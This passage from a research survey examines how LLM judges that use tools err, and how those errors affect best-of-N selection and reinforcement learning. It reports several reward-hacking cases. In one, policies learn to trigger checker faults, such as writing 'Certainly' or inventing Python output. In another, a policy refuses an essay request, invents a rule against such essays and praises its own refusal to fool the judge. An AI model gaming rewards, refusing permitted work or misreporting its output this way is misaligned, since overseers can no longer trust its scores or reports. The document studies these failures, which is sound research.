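Agreement between the tool and the judge is now much weaker evidence than it appeared to be. Overruling the tool is also more likely to be a mistake, because the judge is rarely right when they disagree. Measuring the two accuracies separately would not reveal either change, since each is the same in both columns.

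Sistla and colleagues' agent failed to fetch some code, and this was a shared cause of this kind: it led both the agent and the verifier to get the same two pairs wrong. Independent errors would also produce two out of 20, so the count from a sample this small can't show whether the errors were independent.

Average rates can mislead when the same prompts are difficult for both the tool and the judge. Suppose that half of all prompts are clear, with $a-b$ and $u-v$ both equal to 1, and half are confusing, with both equal to 0.6. Both averages are 0.8, and multiplying them gives a discrimination of 0.64. If good responses are equally common in both halves, the true figure is 0.68 overall, but only 0.36 on the confusing prompts. Iyengar found a similar problem with the GPQA judges, whose pass rates varied with question difficulty. A forecast based on average rates predicted that nine votes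 would add 10.0 percentage points when choosing among 64 answers. The measured gain was 4.8 points, and a forecast that used each question's own rates gave 4.6.

Bringing in other judges helps less than their number suggests. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, a standard approximation for the number of independent judges they are worth is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

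*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.391 among nine frontier models, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.206 and were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Both studies compared verdicts rather than readings of tool output. A second judge that writes its own tool call might catch a coding mistake by the first, but it won't help if both misread the prompt in the same way.

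### Picking the best of several responses

Developers often have a model write $N$ responses to a prompt and use a judge to choose one. Suppose that the selector picks at random among the responses that the judge passes, and returns nothing if none pass. Let $p$ be the share of good responses, $G$ and $B$ the final pass rates for good and bad ones, and $s = pG + (1-p)B$ the overall pass rate. Iyengar shows that

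$$P(\text{a good response is chosen}) = \frac{pG}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The bracketed term is the probability that at least one response passes, and it approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The fraction is the share of passing responses that are good. It doesn't depend on $N$, so generating more responses can't raise the chance of ending up with a good one above this share. With 10% good responses and the rates used earlier, that chance is as follows.

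| Responses per prompt | Perfect tool and perfect reading | Perfect tool, reading with $a=0.97$, $b=0.05$ | Tool with $u=0.95$, $v=0.10$, same reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 37% | 30% |
| 10 | 65% | 54% | 38% |
| 20 | 88% | 65% | 42% |
| 50 | 99% | 68% | 42% |

The judge's errors hardly matter with one response, but with 50 they cause a loss of 31 percentage points, even when the tool is perfect. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the underlying point about unit tests that if a checker sometimes accepts wrong programs, no amount of computing power removes the resulting limit. The paper also found that when a wrong answer is worse than no answer, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

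False passes matter more here than discrimination alone indicates. A judge with $a = 0.93$ and $b = 0.01$ has the same discrimination (0.92) as one with $a = 0.97$ and $b = 0.05$, but its ceiling with a perfect tool is 91% instead of 68%. To reach a ceiling of 95% while keeping $a = 0.97$, the judge could turn at most about 0.6% of fails into passes.

False fails matter most when there are few responses to choose from. In Iyengar's example, an LLM checked patches that a software agent wrote for SWE-bench Verified. With a single attempt per task, accepting only patches that the checker rated above 0.5 lowered the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected correct patches and there were no other patches to use instead.

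The table also treats $p$, $u$ and $v$ as constants, but they vary. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average MATH problem 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved about a third of the problems. The tool's false-pass rate can also depend on which model wrote the response, since a stronger model's mistakes are harder for the same tests to catch. Iyengar used a larger test suite as the reference and found that the original tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, accepted 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs and 31% of GPT-4o's.

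This makes it risky to extrapolate from a small trial. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that accuracy with a few responses generally can't predict accuracy with many. Accuracy with many responses depends on how the judge behaves on the small number it rates most highly, and a small trial contains few of those. Judges that give scores instead of passes show the same problem. Selecting by one combined score that Iyengar tested gave a correct answer for 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with roughly 81% for selection by LLM judges. On GPQA, it gave a correct answer for about 43%, worse than a single judge call.

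A tool's verdict can also serve as a filter, with a separate judge ranking the responses that pass, as in Kang and colleagues' T1. A bad response then has to get past both. For simplicity, suppose the judge also gives pass-or-fail verdicts, makes errors independently of the tool, and passes 80% of good responses and 20% of bad ones. Combined with a tool that passes 95% of good responses and 10% of bad ones, it lets through 76% of good responses and 2% of bad ones. Discrimination, the difference between the two pass rates, falls from 0.85 for the tool alone to 0.74 for the pair. But if 10% of all responses are good, the share of passed responses that are good rises from 51% to 81%.

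The drawback is more false fails, and Kang and colleagues note that their filter cannot recover a correct solution after rejecting it. In their tests on MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct chose among 64 of its own solutions. The filter helped in algebra, number theory and counting, where most errors are in calculation, but lowered accuracy in geometry and on the hardest problems.

### Training a policy on the score

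When a policy trains on a judge's scores, the judge's errors change what the policy writes next, which changes how often the judge makes those errors. This feedback doesn't occur when the judge only picks among finished responses.

Most recent experiments on this question use reinforcement learning with a program that checks each response, sometimes with artificial errors added to the program. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers work up to September 2026, found no training study of agentic verification, so applying these results to judges that read tool output requires some inference.

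A common training method, GRPO, has the policy write a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, the response's advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. With rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average gap in advantage between good and bad responses is

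$$\frac{D}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{s(1-s)},$$

where $s$ is again the overall pass rate. The share $p$ of good responses then changes over time in proportion to

$$\frac{D}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

The policy improves if $D$ is positive, drifts if $D$ is zero, and gets steadily worse if $D$ is negative. A policy that never produces a good response ($p = 0$) can't improve, because training has no good responses to reinforce.

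The result of the product rule goes into this formula. With 10% good responses, the gap is 3.33 if the tool is perfect and the judge reads its output perfectly. The judge's reading errors alone, with $a = 0.97$ and $b = 0.05$, reduce the gap to 2.64, a loss of about a fifth. Adding the tool's errors reduces it to 1.89, or 57% of the original. As long as the errors are random, the smaller gap mainly slows learning. In the mathematical model, the policy still reaches the same final accuracy with enough training.

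Results from experiments with random errors are broadly consistent with this. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while flipping some of the rewards, and accuracy rose when $D$ was positive and fell when it was negative. Gupta and Joshi report that at $D = 0.3$ the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. Training was too short for the noisy runs to catch up. In another study they cover, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, a discrimination of only 0.2, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards.

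*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares the two kinds of error in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaging over six benchmarks and three runs. GRPO scored 48.4 with clean rewards, 47.8 with 10% false fails and 46.8 with 10% false passes. The differences are small, but false passes again lowered the score more than false fails at the same rate.

Not every model is this robust. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although $D$ was still 0.4. Conversely, rewards with no information raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Researchers disagree about why, and one suggestion is that the model's earlier training data included the test problems. A model's earlier training can evidently outweigh the effect that $D$ predicts.

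Two judges with identical error rates can also produce different training signals. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each and measured its average test score on 90 others. In one set of runs, they sometimes reversed every test result for a group of responses. At reversal rates up to 20%, the model stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 it scored without reversals, although the confidence intervals allow for losses of a few points. At 40% and above, it did clearly worse.

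When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of 10% of individual responses, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. Reversing whole groups at the same rate lowered it only to 0.891. Reversing a whole group turns every advantage $A$ into $-A$, so at a reversal rate of $f$ the average is $(1-2f)A$, which has the same sign as $A$ when $f$ is below one half. Reversing single responses distorts the comparisons within a group. A judge that misunderstands a prompt may well be wrong about the whole group. This may do more harm than the whole-group result suggests, because the misunderstanding would probably recur each time the prompt came up, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time.

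Recurring errors are much more dangerous, because a policy can learn to trigger them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, isolated this effect using long sums of decimal numbers, for which an exact checker is easy to write. They added faults to the checker and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps. The checker's error rate alone was a poor predictor of the Qwen model's accuracy on new sums.

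| Fault added to the checker | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Passes a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Fails a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% |
| Fails correct answers that contain a certain formatting mark | 85.2% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% |
| Passes any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Passes any response containing "python" | 0.6% |

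With "Certainly", the model began its answers with the word and kept its working mostly correct. It then received full reward whether or not the sum was right, so the reward gave no incentive for further improvement. With "python", the model learned to write something that looked like code, followed by an invented output. This replaced the step-by-step arithmetic, and accuracy collapsed.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the triggering behaviour appears at the start and whether responses that contain it are better or worse than average. A common trigger leads to a plateau if it goes with correct work and to collapse if it goes with wrong work. A rare trigger that goes with wrong work tends to die out before the policy can exploit it. The initial error rate predicts these outcomes poorly. When they halved the range of wrong answers the checker would accept, by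 accepting only those on one side of the true value, the results got worse, especially for OLMo.

Systematic false fails did less damage. One checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them, but the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Randomness also offered some protection, since neither model exploited the "python" fault when it worked only half the time. A judge that misreads an output only on some runs may therefore be safer as a reward model than one that makes the same mistake every time.

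A policy can learn to influence how a judge reads a tool's output. Suppose a judge with a perfect word counter normally misreads 5% of fails as passes, but misreads 90% when the response ends with a confident statement of its own length. If 1% of responses contain such a statement, the judge's average rate of these errors, $b$, is 5.9%, and its discrimination is 0.91 instead of 0.92. An audit would easily miss this difference. But a policy that gets 10% of its responses right can raise its average reward from 0.14 to 0.91 by always adding the statement. Getting every response right without the statement would give an average reward of 0.97, but is much harder to learn. Once every response contains the statement, discrimination falls to 0.07, even though the word counter still makes no errors.

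Learned judges without tools have misdirected policies in much this way. Instead of running unit tests, Plesner and colleagues had a model read the code and predict whether each test would pass. A policy trained on predictions from Qwen3 30B-A3B peaked at 0.871. One trained on predictions from the smaller Qwen3 4B peaked early at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one was wrong more often when it predicted a pass. These were single runs, and they don't show exactly what the policy exploited.

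Agreement with a reference is not a safeguard either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained policies on the small judges' scores. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning agreed more closely with the larger judge (87.8, where 100 is perfect) than a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first (85.9). Yet policies trained on judges without reasoning earned nearly the maximum score from those judges while the larger judge rated them lower and lower.

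Policies trained on the reasoning judges scored highly with the larger judge too, but Liu and colleagues found that one of them had learned to deceive it. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words, this policy refused, invented a rule against such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which compared responses in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. A word counter could have shown that the essay was missing, but only if the judge had run it on the right part of the text and given the count more weight than the note.

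One response to unreliable passes is to stop rewarding them. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses checkers whose fails are trustworthy but whose passes are often wrong, and trains the policy only on the fails. This suits a tool that reliably detects one kind of fault, provided the judge reports the tool's fails faithfully. It would not help much in the word-count example, because the added statement turns the fails into passes, which the method would leave out of training.

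## How do judges misread correct output?

Tools usually make a judge more accurate, but many of its remaining errors come from misreading what the tools return. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had judges inspect the files, databases, office documents and web pages that other AI agents had worked with, and decide whether the agents had succeeded. With tools, DeepSeek-V3.2's average F1 score rose from 64 to 77 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of a judge's passes that are right with the share of good work it passes.) Shi and colleagues attributed 30% to 83% of the remaining errors to misinterpreted tool output, depending on the type of task and whether the model reasoned at length first. They attributed another 11% to 68% to wrong reasoning about correct evidence, and at most 3% to calling the wrong tool.

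These shares are rough. The 83% comes from Word documents, where the judge assessed only 24 attempts and made a handful of errors. The category is also broad. In the published example, the judge read a Python file of several hundred lines and never checked the layer that contained the bug, because an unrelated edit by the agent had distracted it. This error is closer to a lack of expertise than to misreading a result.

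Judges can also err after reaching a correct verdict, by letting another source overrule it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found that a false note from a supposed expert led judges to abandon correct verdicts.

### The kinds of misreading

A judge may take the wrong value from an output, or the right value in the wrong unit. If a program printed both 321 words and 1,874 characters for the eucalyptus poem, a judge that compared 1,874 with the minimum of 350 words would pass it. A judge may also misapply the permitted margin around a figure. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an LLM judge wrongly failed 13 calls for this reason in a benchmark of phone calls to a utility company.

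When a judge compares several responses, it may attribute a result to the wrong one. The judge of the two letters received counts of 58 and 60, and the numbers alone don't show which is for A and which is for B. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a related mistake, in which a judge without tools blamed agents for errors they had only reported in their teammates' work.

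Judges also treat partial results as complete. *AgentRx* (2026), a study of why agents fail, classifies this as misinterpreting tool output. In *OpenComputer* (2026), an LLM judge assessed agents' work in desktop software from screenshots and could request more. The judge agreed with human graders on 95 of 120 tasks, while a hard-coded checker that inspected the software's final state agreed on 113. A screenshot of a terminal shows only a few lines, so the judge had to infer the rest. The judge disagreed with the humans on only about 8% of individual requirements, but on 21% of tasks, because each task combines several requirements.

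A judge may accept a description of an action as evidence that the action happened. *OmniStepBench* (2026) lists 143 positive scores that a second LLM found unsupported by the record. In one recurring pattern, the judge believed text that merely looked like a tool call. The count of 143 is an estimate because the second LLM could also be wrong.

A failed test doesn't always mean the response is bad. The test may have crashed, or the server it needed may have been down. If TIR-Judge writes a program with a missing bracket, the error comes from the judge's code and isn't evidence about the response.

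Sometimes the recorded verdict contradicts what the judge wrote. In one of Shi and colleagues' cases, an agent had to find a paper and rename it `answer.html`. The judge searched for the file, confirmed that it didn't exist and wrote that the agent had not created it, but the recorded verdict was a pass. Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge ran out of tokens or that the program collecting verdicts picked up an earlier line. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a similar error, caused by the program that collected its verdicts. The program looked for the word "CORRECT" first, found it inside "INCORRECT", and recorded every negative verdict as positive. Impossible totals exposed the mistake. The judge may not have misread anything in either case, but the final scores look as if it had.

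Finally, a judge may treat a narrow result as proof of a broader claim. A program that evaluates $n^2+n+41$ for every whole number $n$ from 0 to 39 gets a prime each time. A judge that concluded the formula always gives primes would be wrong, because $n=40$ gives $41^2$.

### Simple checks on tool results

Judges read tool results almost as a fixed program would when the question is narrow enough. Meyer and colleagues built a benchmark in which voice agents could call 16 tools, for example to take a payment or turn on paperless billing. They compared a verifier written in code with two LLM verifiers, gpt-5.6-terra and gpt-5.6-luna, on 97 completed attempts from September 2026. All three ran the same 744 checks on the same extracts of the record. Each check specified what to look for, including the expected value and the permitted margin.

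| Evidence for the check | Checks | terra disagreed with code | luna disagreed with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls or tool results | 248 | 1 | 1 |
| Tool calls and the order of the conversation | 34 | 2 | 1 |
| Speech | 457 | 4 | 6 |
| Speech and a tool result | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 744 | 7 | 8 |

When Meyer and colleagues reviewed the 15 disagreements between the code and the LLMs, they sided with the LLM in seven and with the code in eight. All the code's errors came from parsing speech, where it confused postal codes with quantities and the number of payments with the number of months. The LLMs' errors included missing that an agent had switched a setting off and on again, overlooking a clause, and giving a verdict that didn't match the evidence they quoted. Comparing their verdicts can't reveal cases where the code and the LLM were both wrong.

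The form of the question probably contributed to this result. An earlier LLM judge, given requirements in ordinary prose, agreed with the code on 76 of the 88 calls that the code could fully score. The later judge, given explicit checks and matching extracts, agreed on 85. Meyer and colleagues changed both the wording and the evidence, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

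A judge can also reach a wrong verdict by accurately reading a faulty record of a tool call that worked. Meyer and colleagues found such errors in the benchmark's main run of 4,200 calls, where they audited 228 verdicts against the agents' logs and the billing system's own ledger. They found no wrong verdicts in a broad sample of 72 calls, but 43 false fails and one false pass among 116 suspected errors. The most common cause, in 17 calls, was an outdated marker in the record indicating an interruption. In other calls, the record lacked a tool result or timestamped it earlier than the call that produced it. The audit concentrated on suspicious cases, so it doesn't give an overall error rate.

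### Accepting too little or demanding too much

A judge can understand a tool's output but misjudge what it takes to meet a requirement. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 judges on 2,458 cases. Each case pairs one requirement with either a research report or the full log of a coding agent's work, and human annotators decided whether the work met the requirement. The judges ran no tools, but the coding logs contain the agent's tool calls and their outputs. The logs average about 49,000 tokens, compared with 7,000 for the reports.

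Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the best judge on reports, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 was the best on coding logs, with 89.4%. Human annotators had similar averages, 94.5% and 90.5%, when measured against the labels agreed after a review of their disagreements.

Peng and colleagues examined the errors of leading models and found two main types. In partial satisfaction, the judge accepts some of the required evidence as if it were all of it, which produces false passes. One requirement was to combine similar tests into parameterised tests, which run the same code on several inputs. GPT-5.4 passed the work on the basis of a few such tests, even though other tests were still repetitive. Another rule required agents to read a file before editing it. An agent created a file and then edited it without reading it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed this because it treated the new file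 as already known.

Requirement expansion is the opposite mistake: the judge adds a condition that the requirement doesn't contain and fails correct output for not meeting it. For example, a report described GitHub's filters for code that matches public code, as required, but Claude Opus 4.7 failed it for not explicitly calling the filters a necessary safeguard.

The same model can be strict on one kind of task and lenient on another. On coding logs, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more lenient, and Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting.

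The three models' errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding logs. Peng and colleagues conclude that errors depend more on the model than on the difficulty of the requirement. But if overlap means the share of cases that both judges got wrong out of those that at least one got wrong, independent errors at roughly the models' error rates would overlap by only about 4% and 7%. The models would then share errors more often than chance predicts, as the studies of correlated judges found, and a second judge would catch fewer of the first's mistakes than if their errors were independent.

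### Test failures at Meta

A judge can see that a test failed without knowing what the failure means. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes new tests for each risky change to the company's code and keeps those that pass on the old code and fail on the new. Such a failure shows that the code's behaviour has changed, but the engineer may have intended the change, or the test may be faulty.

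Engineers reviewed 600 code changes with such failures and listed patterns that suggest a false alarm. Some come from infrastructure, such as a broken test runner or a web server that is down. Others come from the test itself, which may use a badly built stand-in for another part of the program or require a function to run a certain number of times when the number doesn't matter.

Three LLM judges (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) assess whether each failure reveals an unexpected bug. They receive the test's code, the error message and execution trace, the code change, and an LLM's summary of what the change was meant to do. Each judge rates the likelihood of a bug as high, medium or low, and the system takes the median. Llama also answers yes or no, and the system converts the probability of that answer into a second score.

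When these scores strongly indicated a false alarm, they were right more than 98% of the time. Becker and colleagues caution against reading much into this figure, because nearly all the failures were false alarms and a judge that dismissed every failure would also score highly. They give more weight to the 70% reduction in human review, which they believe didn't cause any real bugs to be missed. The judges agreed only modestly with a separate set of fixed rules for spotting false alarms.

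Becker and colleagues contacted engineers about 41 test failures that remained after screening by the judges, the rules and human reviewers. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. A judge that treated every failed test as proof of bad code would have been wrong about the other 33.

### When a computation replaces an argument

A model can also read a correct number accurately and still rely too heavily on it. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) describes tool-induced myopia, in which access to a tool narrows a model's reasoning to what the tool can compute. In the paper's main example, a model has to find a minimum. Without a code interpreter it derives the answer step by step, but with one it runs numerical searches and presents the smallest value it finds. The answer is correct and the code ran properly, but the model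 never shows that no smaller value exists.

To measure the effect, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built PyMath, a set of 1,679 competition problems that an LLM selected because Python is useful for them but can't fully solve them by itself. Seven models, including GPT-5, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, attempted 1,000 of the problems with and without an interpreter. These models solved problems rather than judging answers, and all date from 2025 or earlier.

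Fatahi Bayat and colleagues checked final answers and, for solutions with correct answers, also measured the reasoning in three ways. GPT-5 checked how many steps of a reference solution were missing and chose the better-reasoned of each model's two solutions. A smaller model trained to spot faulty steps scored each solution separately.

| Average over seven models | Without interpreter | With interpreter |
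|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37.6% | 43.3% |
| Reference steps missing | 45.9% | 48.8% |
| Preferred for its reasoning | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Step-by-step score | 76.7 | 71.1 |

The average loss in reasoning is modest, and not every model followed the pattern. GPT-5 preferred the solutions Claude Opus 4 wrote with the interpreter 58.6% of the time, although they scored 20 points lower on the step-by-step measure. A solution can also lack reference steps because it takes a different valid route. The gap generally widened as models made more tool calls, but this may be because harder problems require more calls.

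Among problems that a model solved correctly both with and without the interpreter, logic errors were more common with it in all seven models, and unsupported assumptions in six. Algebra and arithmetic errors fell in four. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also inspected ten high-risk solutions per model by hand and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. These solutions were chosen because they had correct answers but scored poorly on the reasoning measures, so this is not the rate among solutions in general. Weaker models often used telltale phrases such as "systematic checks show", while GPT-5 tended to substitute a code result for a missing derivation without comment.

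A judge that checks only the final value cannot detect any of this. That may not matter when the prompt asks only for a number, but when it asks for a proof, the judge will pass a numerical search that happened to find the right answer. Used as a reward model, such a judge would also favour the interpreter, which raised final accuracy in six of the seven models, and would not reward the policy for supplying the missing argument. The judge needs to see the steps and be instructed to assess them. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compares a judge that sees only an agent's answer with one that sees every step and is told to fail a correct answer reached in the wrong way.

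Judges with an interpreter could do the same. When asked whether a proof is valid, a judge might test the theorem on a few hundred cases, find no exception and pass the proof. The PyMath results make this plausible but don't show how often it happens.

Two remedies raised the share of comparisons won by the version of GPT-4.1 with the interpreter. Adding a single sentence that told the model to treat code results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically raised the share from 45.6% to 52.7%, but final accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Further training on pairs of solutions, in which the preferred one reasoned properly and the rejected one relied on the tool, raised the share to 58.2% and accuracy to 27.6%. The step-by-step score fell under both remedies, so neither fully repaired the reasoning.

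### What surrounds the evidence

The text around a piece of evidence affects how a judge interprets it. Kumar and colleagues showed this with Gemini 2.5 Flash by varying the judge's input and comparing the errors it reported with those human annotators had marked. The judge ran no searches, but search results would reach a judge in much the same form.

Irrelevant text did limited harm. When Kumar and colleagues hid the right source among 2, 5 or 10 unrelated documents, the judge's recall (the share of real errors it found) fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. Cutting the source down to the three sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text, lowered recall only slightly, from 92.7% to 90.8%, but raised false complaints from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Shi and colleagues instead had an LLM summarise long web pages before the judge saw them, which adds another chance of misreading.

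A correct reference answer can be more harmful than irrelevant text. Kumar and colleagues had the judge check news summaries sentence by sentence. Given the original article, it wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences. Adding a good human-written summary raised that figure to 70% and erased 82% of the article's gain in precision (the share of the judge's complaints that are right). This probably happened because good summaries select different facts. The judge seems to have compared the two summaries and flagged whatever the reference left out, even when the article supported it.

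On a set of questions that each had one right answer, adding the reference answer to the source raised balanced accuracy by about 5 percentage points. A tool that returns a reference answer is therefore useful for checking a sum, but it could mislead a judge of essays or poems.

When Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and told the judge to cite one for every error it reported, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and recall fell by only half a percentage point. In a separate test on summaries, having the judge restate the source before judging lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 66.5%, although most of the restatements were faithful.

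Judges can also become less accurate when one prompt asks several questions, especially when the evidence is long. Peng and colleagues had six models check several requirements in a single call instead of one at a time. On research reports, the effect was small and mixed. On coding logs, every model became less accurate once a call contained four or five requirements, often by more than 10 percentage points. GLM-5.1 lost 35 points with five requirements. The judge has to find separate evidence for each requirement in the same long log, where a relevant tool result may be thousands of tokens from the edit or repair needed to interpret it.

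## When do judges overrule correct output?

A judge overrules output when it understands the output but decides against it. This is hard to distinguish from misreading when the output is a long log, but easy when it is one short answer that leaves little to interpret. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on this simpler case. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to decide whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. The judges ran no tools, but a reference answer is like tool output because it comes from outside the judge and should settle the verdict.

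### A reference answer that the judge doesn't believe

Lee and colleagues took about 3,450 questions from four datasets and gave each a second, false reference answer. In a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the original reference is Shere Khan and one replacement is the actor Bing Russell. GPT-4o then wrote one candidate answer to match each reference, which makes four pairings of candidate and reference per question. A judge that follows the reference, whether original or false, passes candidates that match it and fails those that don't.

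Let $\text{ACC}^o$ be a judge's accuracy with the original references and $\text{ACC}^s$ its accuracy with the swapped ones, each averaged over matching and non-matching candidates. The measure of interest is the drop,

$$\text{ACC}^o - \text{ACC}^s,$$

which is zero for a judge that always follows the reference.

A random swap replaces the correct reference with another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as one person's name for another's. A plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, which Lee and colleagues kept only if all 13 judges considered it wrong. The table gives the range of drops across the four datasets, in percentage points. The last two columns show what judges did after random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions. The "thinking" models reason at length before giving a verdict.

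| Judge | Drop, random swap | Drop, plausible swap | Passed answers that match the reference | Passed original answers that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 to 49 | 8 to 22 | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13 to 41 | 4 to 16 | 32% | 19% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14 to 60 | 0 to 13 | 30% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7 to 58 | 0 to 16 | 47% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 3 to 40 | 0 to 10 | 93% | 76% |
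| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 2 to 14 | 0 to 4 | 94% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 99% | 8% |

On SciQ, GPT-4o passed answers that matched the reference and answers that contradicted it at almost the same rate, so its discrimination was about zero. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B had a discrimination of about −0.3 because they passed the answer that fit their training more often than the one the reference supported. The thinking models usually accepted an answer that matched a false reference, but they often also accepted the true answer, which the reference ruled out. The thinking models therefore produced mostly false passes when they overruled the reference, while GPT-4o produced mostly false fails.

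Larger models in the same family were not reliably better. On one general-knowledge set, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy dropped by 30 points, while the 7-billion-parameter version's dropped by 24. GPT-5, from August 2025, was the newest judge in the test, and its near-perfect results suggest that current judges may follow a short reference much more faithfully than GPT-4o did.

The judges' own knowledge seems to cause the overruling. The drop was larger when the false reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. Lee and colleagues also collected questions on which a judge's answer differed from the original reference, and made the judge's answer the new reference. The drop then nearly vanished, so the judges could do the task when the swapped reference agreed with them.

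On those questions, however, the judge followed the original reference about as well as it followed its own answer, even though the two contradicted each other. The judge had mostly got these questions wrong, so it may have had little confidence in its answer, or found the original reference reasonable once it saw it. Disagreement alone doesn't seem to make a judge overrule a reference. How confident the judge is in its answer and how absurd the reference looks also matter.

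Instructions helped only in part. When the prompt told GPT-4o to base its verdict solely on the reference, the drops after random swaps shrank from 27–49 points to 19–34. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the drops after plausible swaps, but on three of the four datasets it increased the drops after random swaps, which reached 66 points on SciQ. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases that GPT-4o got right with the standard prompt and wrong when it reasoned first. In all 50, its written reasoning relied on the model's own knowledge instead of the reference. For the Mowgli question, GPT-4o understood the reference and noted that the candidate repeated it, but failed the candidate because it judged that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan.

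A reference answer is an imperfect stand-in for tool output because, in this task, the reference defines what counts as correct. A word counter's result does not, and a judge that wrote the call itself may have good reason to doubt the result, for instance if the program dropped a stanza. Judges might therefore overrule tools more readily than references. But they followed references best where their own beliefs were weak, and a judge has no memorized length for a poem it has never seen. To overrule a count of 321, a judge would need a competing figure, like the 392 that the text-only judge produced for the eucalyptus poem.

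### Judges that solve the problem first

Judges often produce such competing figures by solving the problem themselves. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as judges of one another's responses to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges had no tools or reference answers. They were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. As problems got harder, the judges accepted fewer of the correct responses, while how often they rejected wrong responses showed no clear trend. Two Qwen3 models that reason at length also accepted fewer of the correct responses to harder problems.

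The transcripts suggest that a judge works out its own answer, compares the response with it, and rejects the response if the two differ. The judge's answer is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem, so the judge is also more likely to reject a correct response.

To see how common this was, Zhou and colleagues sampled 5,000 of GPT-4o's verdicts on correct responses at each difficulty level. GPT-4.1-mini, given the correct answer, checked whether GPT-4o had produced its own solution and whether that solution contained an error. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false fails contained such an error. The labels come from a small model and show only that the error and the false fail occurred together. By these labels, most of the false fails had other causes.

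On multiple-choice problems, this way of judging can do worse than guessing. Suppose that a judge solves a problem with $k$ options, is right with probability $q$, and passes a response only if it matches the judge's answer. If wrong answers are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the judge passes correct responses at rate $q$ and wrong ones at rate $(1-q)/(k-1)$, so its discrimination is

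$$D = q - \frac{1-q}{k-1}.$$

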